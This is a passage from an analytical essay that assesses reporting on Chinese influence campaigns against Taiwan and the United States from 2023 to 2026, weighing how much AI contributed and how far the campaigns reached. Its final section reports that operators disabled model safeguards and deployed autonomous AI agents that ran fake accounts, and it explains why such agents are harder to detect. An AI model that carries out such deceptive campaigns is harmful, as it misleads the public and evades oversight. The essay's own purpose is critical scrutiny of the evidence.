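Hsu, Chien and Myers correctly expected more AI-generated content, but little of it was subtle. The campaign that best fits their description of domestic themes began two months before their article and did not depend on AI. After news broke in September of a plan to bring in Indian workers, posts warned that 100,000 of them would make Taiwan an "island of sexual assault". Ferenczy and Lau describe how Chinese media and fake accounts amplified a fear that many Taiwanese shared, but say it is hard to attribute the controversy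 to Chinese actors. The controversy led to a small street protest.

A forgery made without AI also spread further than the avatars in some respects. A separate network, which ASPI considered more sophisticated than Spamouflage, circulated a fake DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate son. Its accounts and others like them mentioned the "son" nearly 20,000 times, including over 13,000 times on the day before the vote. The China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported the allegation that day.

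### Why Lai's victory does not settle the question

Lai won with 40 percent of the vote. Hou Yu-ih of the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, got 33 percent and Ko got 26. The Hill concluded from the result that Chinese propaganda had not greatly influenced voters.

The election result alone can't show whether the Chinese campaign changed any votes. If Lai would have won by 42 percent to 31 without the campaign, and it moved two points from him to Hou, he would still have won by the actual result of about 40 percent to 33. The opposition had also failed to agree on a joint candidate in November, so Lai could lose some votes and still win.

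The DPP lost its majority in the legislature on the same day that Lai won, so the election results alone don't show whether the campaign worked. ASPI thought voters' dissatisfaction with the DPP's domestic policies and the cost of living was a more likely cause of the loss than the campaign. China may also have aims beyond one election. Niven (2024), in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War*, writes that hurting the DPP at the polls is only one of China's aims.

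ASPI judged that the operations "likely had a minimal impact" and credited Taiwan's civil society. That is plausible, particularly for the Spamouflage videos, but ASPI did not measure the impact. In the same article, its analysts write that effectiveness is difficult to assess and call for research on how particular stories affected opinion.

Chang, Wang and Fang's study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review has much more data but does not fill this gap. They used about 140,000 messages that people had forwarded to Cofacts for checking, and looked for the same stories on Facebook and PTT. Taiwan's relations with the United States and China were the largest of the main election themes, with 10,826 messages. About half of the false stories about the United States portrayed it as too weak or troubled to help anyone, for instance by claiming that it had printed trillions of dollars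 and pushed down Taiwanese wages.

Researchers linked any two PTT users who had commented on more than 200 of the same posts. One tight cluster of users became active at exactly 10 a.m., as if starting a work shift. The researchers did not identify who ran the cluster.

Their data ends on November 10, 2023, before the Tsai video, the *Secret History* and the Gou recordings. Messages sent to a fact-checking service also show what made people suspicious, which may not be what persuaded them. None of these studies compared voters who saw this material with similar voters who did not, so none measured its effect.

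### Shadow Play

Unlike Spamouflage's videos, which drew few viewers, another set of AI-narrated channels seemed to have a large audience. ASPI's *Shadow Play*, published in December 2023, describes at least 30 YouTube channels that had posted more than 4,500 videos since mid-2022. The channels had nearly 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. The videos were in English and were not specifically about Taiwan's election. Their message was that China was winning the technology war, American alliances were cracking and the dollar was weak.

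Most of the videos were video essays, a popular YouTube format in which a narrator makes an argument over stock footage and other clips. An AI-generated voice read the script, so the operators could produce English videos quickly without hiring English speakers. A few channels also used on-screen avatars from Sogou, a Chinese technology company, and Synthesia, the apparent source of the Wolf News presenters. One video announced that China had made a 1-nanometre chip, about a decade earlier than the industry expected.

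The Times also covered the findings. beSpacific's *Pro-China YouTube Network Used AI to Malign US Report Finds* reproduces part of the Times article, including the detail that some scripts read like direct translations from Chinese. The excerpt has no byline, so it doesn't show whether Myers wrote the article.

The network's link to the Chinese state was uncertain. ASPI's analysts thought the operator probably spoke Mandarin, but its behaviour did not closely match any known state operation. They tentatively concluded that it "could be a commercial actor" with some degree of state direction, funding or encouragement. Jacinta Keast, who wrote the report, went further in Radio Free Asia's *China uses AI to generate propaganda on YouTube, report finds*, saying the campaign was "probably" directed or supported by the state through a contractor or a patriotic company.

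Keast had two main reasons. Many of the stories had appeared first, or only, in mainland Chinese media, and the operators made less effort to earn money than a business normally would, with only one channel having partly monetised its videos. But anyone who reads Chinese can take material from the mainland press at no cost, and at least one channel took money from American and Canadian companies, so the evidence would also fit a badly run content business. After ASPI reported the network, YouTube removed ten channels for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and nine for spam, neither of which shows whether a government was involved.

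ASPI called Shadow Play possibly one of the most successful China-related influence operations on social media. Its videos averaged about 27,000 views each, far more than Spamouflage usually gets. That count includes repeat views and does not show where viewers live, how long they watched or whether they already agreed with the videos. Some viewers complained in the comments about the artificial voices. ASPI saw signs of a real audience in the comments but said that only further research by YouTube could show whether the views were genuine, manipulated or both.

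If they were mostly genuine, the videos' format probably explains more than the use of AI does. Spamouflage also used AI voices and presenters, but to read out a smear book, while Shadow Play made the sort of video that people interested in chips and railways already watch.

### Taiwan in 2026

More recent operations have also tried to build an audience before turning to politics. The Online Citizen's *Chinese marketing firm embedded pro-Beijing narratives in Taiwan lifestyle pages, RSF finds* (2026) covers an investigation by Reporters Without Borders into the company Wubianjie. Its pages publish mostly non-political content and occasionally a political post. One argued that Iran only needed to make the fight costly enough for the United States, not to defeat it.

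ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* found the same pattern on YouTube. A channel called Firefly posted heartwarming AI-narrated stories about Taiwanese kindness to foreigners for three months, then switched to praising KMT politicians. *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* (Lin, 2026) identified 294 fake Threads accounts posing as women looking for Taiwanese husbands. The accounts seemed to be preparation for the local elections of November 2026.

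These methods, not all of which need AI, resemble the subtler posts that Hsu, Chien and Myers described in 2023. For *Fabricating the Facts* (2026), Schneider interviewed Taiwanese fact-checkers, analysts and officials and concluded that AI was "not yet a major factor" in the spread of contested information in Taiwan, because low-tech manipulation still worked. Uncertainties like those about Shadow Play persist. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) describes another automated YouTube network, whose motive remains unclear. Some of its videos reported naval clashes between the Philippines and Malaysia that both navies denied.

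The most direct evidence of AI use is part of a prompt left by mistake in a post from a Chinese content farm, a site that publishes large numbers of cheaply made articles. A team led by Austin Wang, who co-wrote the Harvard study, found it. Jao reports that the prompt asked for a rewrite in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience, in no more than 500 words and with the historical facts preserved. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it stayed in the post's editing history.

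The prompt shows that the farm used AI to write specifically for Taiwan, but not who ordered the article or whether anyone read it. It also does not show that the article was false, since it included an instruction to keep the history accurate. OECD's *Chinese AI-Generated Propaganda Targets Taiwanese Social Media* (2026) nevertheless classifies the case as disinformation, in a summary labelled as AI-generated.

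A fluent rewrite of this kind would also lack the simplified characters and conversion errors that gave away the Lai memes and the *Secret History* in 2024.

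## From fake American voters to AI agents, 2024 to 2026

On April 1, 2024, seven months before the American presidential election, the Times published an article by Tiffany Hsu and Myers about fake Chinese accounts posing as supporters of Donald Trump. Political Wire's *China’s Efforts to Influence U.S. Election Raise Alarms* (2024) quotes the opening, which describes a "potential tactical shift". Beijing seemed more willing to target particular candidates and parties, including President Biden. The September 2023 forecast that China was building accounts for this election appeared to be coming true.

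Hsu and Myers also reported that the new approach was more successful than Spamouflage's usual spam. Much of their evidence came from two research groups. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) had found a handful of fake Trump supporters on X. Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist, had shared a post from one of them with his 2.2 million followers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, had found 170 inauthentic pages and accounts on Facebook.

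### The fake Trump supporters

ISD published its findings on the same day as the article, in *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US* (Thomas, 2024), which described four accounts. One of them, @WubbaLubbaDub18, began in 2020 as an ordinary Spamouflage account that smeared Hong Kong's protesters in Mandarin. It stopped posting in April 2022 and returned in May 2023, posing as a Trump supporter and writing in English, except for one reply to the Trump campaign that the operator apparently forgot to translate. Another account, "Ben", claimed to be a 43-year-old from Los Angeles. His photograph belonged to a Danish travel blogger, and several of his posts matched those of known Spamouflage accounts word for word.

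These slips are good evidence that the accounts belonged to the network, and they explain why the sample was so small. In *How a Chinese Influence Operation Is Targeting Pro-Trump Communities Online* (2024), Thomas wrote that the link could be proved only because the operators had reused old accounts. If they had opened new ones or deleted the old posts, an outside researcher would have had very little evidence. The four accounts could have been the whole experiment or a small part of it.

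AI had little to do with the accounts' success. @WubbaLubbaDub18 posted AI-generated "movie posters" after its return, and at first nobody responded to any of its posts. They began getting responses in mid-May 2023, when the account started talking to real Trump supporters, and by the end of the month they were drawing dozens of reactions. The accounts also joined follow trains and copied viral posts from popular American accounts. Ben's spelling mistakes suggested to Thomas that a person was writing his posts.

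Ben's big success came on February 18, 2024, with a video from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The video alleged that Biden and the CIA had sent a neo-Nazi to fight in Ukraine, although records show the man was on parole in Florida at the time. Jones reposted it, and by March 4 his post had 365,500 views, about a sixth of the follower count the Times gave for him. Ben's original had 416,100. Some people must have seen both posts, but how many is unknown.

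That is a large audience by Spamouflage's standards. But the video was Russian propaganda with no obvious benefit to China, and no one has reported that it was made with AI.

In September 2023, Spamouflage's ordinary accounts celebrated the chip in a Huawei phone as a Chinese victory over American sanctions and got little or no response from real users. @WubbaLubbaDub18 presented the same chip as a failure of the Biden administration, and its two posts got between 16,000 and 20,000 views each, with hundreds of apparently genuine reactions. The account belonged to the same network and carried the same underlying message, but Trump supporters took it for one of their own.

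The Facebook network was bigger and did much worse. FDD's *Much Ado About ‘Somethings’* (2024), published five days before the Times article, counted more than 450 pages and profiles, not 170, and found "almost no reach" beyond the network itself. The central page, The War of Somethings, had about 3,000 followers, many of them probably fake.

This network did use AI. In one profile photo, the glasses blended into the wearer's head, and pictures of the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui behind bars showed him with misshapen hands. Many comments were in quotation marks, which ChatGPT often puts around a translation. In the cases behind the April article, the accounts with the most AI-generated content were not the ones that drew an audience.

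### Was the tactic working?

In September, Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) described a larger sample of Spamouflage accounts, 15 on X and one on TikTok, that posed as Americans or as activists concerned with the United States, along with a fake news outlet, Harlan Report. One account, posing as an anti-war activist, blamed a three-week silence on a relapse of depression. Like ISD's accounts, they often shared posts from real Americans, but they mostly failed to find an audience, whereas ISD's had found one. One of them set up an X community called "NO WAR" that attracted 25 members, 11 of whom were Spamouflage accounts on Graphika's list.

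The exception was a video on Harlan Report's TikTok account that mocked Biden and received 1.5 million views. Within 15 months, the outlet's X account was supposedly run by three different people: a military veteran in New York, a 29-year-old Trump supporter and a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. The account once used a portrait that was probably AI-generated. But the outlet's videos were typically clips from real American news programmes with a short caption across the top, which anyone can make with a phone.

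Jack Stubbs of Graphika was not impressed by the TikTok post's 1.5 million views. In Michigan Public's *China is pushing divisive political messages online using fake U.S. voters* (2024), he compared the operation to throwing spaghetti at a wall and said that "every now and then a little bit of it will stick". TikTok banned the account. Graphika did not report how many of those views came from the United States.

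The April article was right that Spamouflage had found a better disguise and could reach real Americans with it. Its suggestion of growing success is less well supported, since most of Graphika's later, larger sample did worse. Neither sample is representative, because researchers find the operators who make mistakes, and more careful ones may have done better undetected.

The accounts that Graphika identified attacked Trump as well as Biden and, later, Kamala Harris, although a reader of the article might also have concluded that Beijing wanted Trump to win. DFRLab's *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024), published on the eve of the vote, notes that American intelligence agencies saw no Chinese preference for either presidential candidate. Chinese accounts had instead attacked members of Congress who were hostile to Beijing, for instance by accusing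 Representative Michael McCaul of insider trading. Hsu and Myers were therefore right to expect attacks on particular politicians, though the clearest targets were further down the ballot.

### A campaign against one family

Myers and Hsu returned to Spamouflage in June 2024 with The New York Times' *New Tactic in China's Information War*, about Deng Yuwen, a Chinese writer living in exile near Philadelphia, and his 16-year-old daughter. The attacks began in February, after Deng compared Xi Jinping's senior officials to the Gang of Four, the radical faction around Mao Zedong. Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub counted more than 5,700 posts about the daughter on X alone. The posts falsely called her a drug user, an arsonist and a prostitute, and at least one offered $8,000 to anyone who would assault her.

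Meta said it had removed Facebook accounts targeting the family while working on Spamouflage, which supports Clemson's attribution. It added that the activity had not gained much traction on Facebook, which may well be true but is a poor measure of the harm.

The operators were trying to reach people who knew Deng's daughter, not the general public. They posted in replies to Deng, on the accounts of local schools, on community pages and on a site that helps parents choose a school. Two hundred views from her teachers, classmates and neighbours could hurt her more than 200,000 from strangers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Philly-area journalist criticized the Chinese government. Then they targeted his daughter*, Deng learned of the posts from staff at her school, so the posts had reached at least some of the people around her.

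Better measures of harm would be how many people who know the victim saw the posts, how long the posts remain easy to find, and whether anyone stops speaking because of them. When the Times article appeared, the attacks still came up in Google searches for Deng and his daughter. More posts followed after he spoke to the newspaper. Deng told the Inquirer that the campaign would not change how he writes, but seeing what happened to his family could have deterred other exiles with children from speaking.

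The case is weaker evidence of AI use. Myers and Hsu described "doctored images" that put the daughter's face on other women's bodies, and the Inquirer called them "digitally altered". Neither article says that an AI program made them, and ordinary photo-editing software could have done so. Much of the English was stilted and ungrammatical, which suggests that it did not come from a good language model.

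Myers and Hsu also mistakenly wrote in the article that the 34 Chinese officers charged in 2023 worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The officers worked for the national police, which Meta and others have linked to Spamouflage.

### Myers's coverage in 2025

In June 2025, Myers and Thompson wrote about AI and elections more broadly in *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy*, reporting that AI had begun to affect election results. Their main example was Romania, where officials said that a Russian operation using AI had tainted the 2024 presidential election, and a court annulled the first round.

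They also cited a survey by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists based in Switzerland. The panel found 215 instances of AI use in the 2024 elections, in more than 80 percent of the contests, and classed the role of AI as harmful in 69 percent of cases. These numbers show how common AI has become in campaigns, not its effect on voters. They also include only uses that somebody had noticed, because the panel worked from government statements, research and news reports.

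*AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025), in the copy published by Oman Observer, mentions China only once, alongside Russia, as one of the autocratic countries behind the "most intensive deceptive uses" of AI, and gives no Chinese example. For Spamouflage, at least, the evidence from 2024 supports the word "intensive" much better than it supports any effect on an election result.

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university in Utah. A week later, The New York Times (2025) published Myers's article *Russia, China and Iran Use Kirk's Murder to Stoke Conspiracy Theories and Division*. In the opening sentence, Myers accuses the three countries of spreading "thousands of false or incendiary claims". He based this on a count by NewsGuard, which found 6,200 mentions of Kirk in the three countries' official media. Those mentions were not necessarily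 false or incendiary, and Myers does not report how many were Chinese.

The article's one example of a false claim from the Chinese side is a post by a "pro-China account" on X, which said the suspect had donated $224 to Trump's campaign in 2020. Myers added that China had portrayed the United States, "not inaccurately", as deeply divided. The article does not discuss AI-generated content from China.

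Pekingnology's *How did "China Use Kirk’s Murder to Stoke Conspiracy Theories and Division"?* (2025), a reply from a newsletter about China, appeared the next day. It argued that the account was not pro-China, since it constantly mocked the Chinese Communist Party as well as Trump. The post had 50,200 views and 67 reposts after a week. It seemed to be copied from a podcaster, probably an American, whose post had at least 236,700 views before she deleted it.

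Pekingnology went a little too far in calling it impossible for the government to control such an account, since Spamouflage's operators do use false identities. But it was up to NewsGuard and the Times to show a connection, and neither did. As with the rumours about the Maui fires, Americans had started this one and given it most of its audience.

Myers also wrote that NewsGuard's findings "underscored" a remark by Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, about bots from Russia and China that were encouraging violence. The findings did not support the remark about China, since the article identifies no Chinese bots and no Chinese call for violence. McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, told Michigan Public that the state media messages were meant for audiences in China, which fits poorly with a campaign to divide Americans.

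In The Week's *China points out the ‘truth’ to New York Times* (2025), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian objected to "spreading false information to slander China". Such denials are routine, but this one is consistent with a later independent study by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which found that Russian state-affiliated actors had exploited the killing with heavily politicised coverage and that China "did not follow suit". The headline's claim about China is the weakest in Myers's coverage of the subject.

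### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024), published that May, provided better evidence than any earlier publication of how the network used text generators. OpenAI could read the requests sent to its chatbot, while most researchers have to guess from a finished post whether AI wrote it.

The operators had asked ChatGPT to write comments and articles, summarise posts by critics of the Chinese government and debug a website that denounced "traitors" abroad. But AI seemed to produce only a minority of their output. Many of the accounts that posted ChatGPT's text posted more material, before and after, in the unidiomatic English of a human writer.

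OpenAI found no sign that AI had brought the network an audience. OpenAI's investigators were the only people who had viewed some of the posts. In April 2024, one account posted an AI-generated comment attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and all ten replies came from accounts in the same operation.

Two years later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of ChatGPT users, both probably in China. One group, likely employees of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, campaigned against American data centres. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. The message was that AI was driving up household electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the cartoons on X with links to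 real news stories.

The other group attacked Trump's tariffs and American technology policy. One cartoon showed Trump swinging a hammer at a wall labelled "Global Future", according to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026). The operators specified that Xi should not appear. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The operators' vocabulary suggested a connection with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

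Neither campaign seems to have reached many people. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. On the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads from one to six, OpenAI put Spamouflage in Category Two in 2024. *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) puts the tariff campaign in Category One. Both categories describe operations that never broke out. The tariff campaign rated lower because it stayed on one platform while Spamouflage was active on many, so the lower rating does not mean that fewer people saw it. OpenAI published no view counts for either 2026 campaign.

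The operators had begun to use AI for a wider range of work. The data-centre group also used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to several platforms automatically and to polish internal reports. One report contained a plan to build believable Facebook personas, test different topics, buy advertisements and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones. Some operators were now thinking about how to find an audience, which Spamouflage had neglected for years. These cases do not show that AI's share of Spamouflage's output had grown, because OpenAI did not attribute either campaign to that network and sees only the operators who choose its products.

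OpenAI also has an interest in the subject. CyberScoop pointed out that the company was raising money to build data centres and was "not a neutral party", but added that it had not blamed foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. Independent researchers quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. The Chinese Embassy told Reuters that it did not know the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears". Outsiders can look at the posts on X, but they cannot check the prompts on which the attribution heavily depends.

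### Campaigns run by AI agents

In August 2025, the Times reported on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that described using AI to monitor public debate and produce propaganda for particular audiences. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any election-related work.

A year later, the newspaper described operations in which AI did nearly everything. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), which Myers did not co-write, relied on American officials and security researchers. It reported that China, Iran and groups in Israel had all run such campaigns in the preceding months.

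The operators started with Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases turned off the safeguards against creating fake accounts. They used the models to build agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks without supervision. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated the messages. In the data-centre campaign, people still requested each batch of comments.

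The officials spoke anonymously, and Frenkel and colleagues called the campaigns crude. The use of Chinese models also doesn't indicate who was responsible, since Iranian and Israeli operators used them too.

Even crude agents could make detection harder. Thomas caught the fake Trump supporters because people had recycled old accounts, and FDD noticed that the Facebook network it investigated stopped for lunch at noon in Beijing. An agent can open new accounts as needed and work without breaks. If the model runs on the operator's own computer, no chatbot company can read the prompts. OpenAI had already reported in February 2026 that one Chinese operation favoured locally run Chinese models. Social media platforms would then hold much of the remaining evidence.

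More accounts alone would not solve Spamouflage's old problem of finding readers, and an AI agent posing as an American would still have to find somebody willing to talk to it. If it did, the conversation might be persuasive. Prowly's *Steven Lee Myers*, a profile of the reporter, lists an article from late 2025 on experiments with chatbots. In one study, a short conversation with a trained chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as a traditional political advertisement on television.
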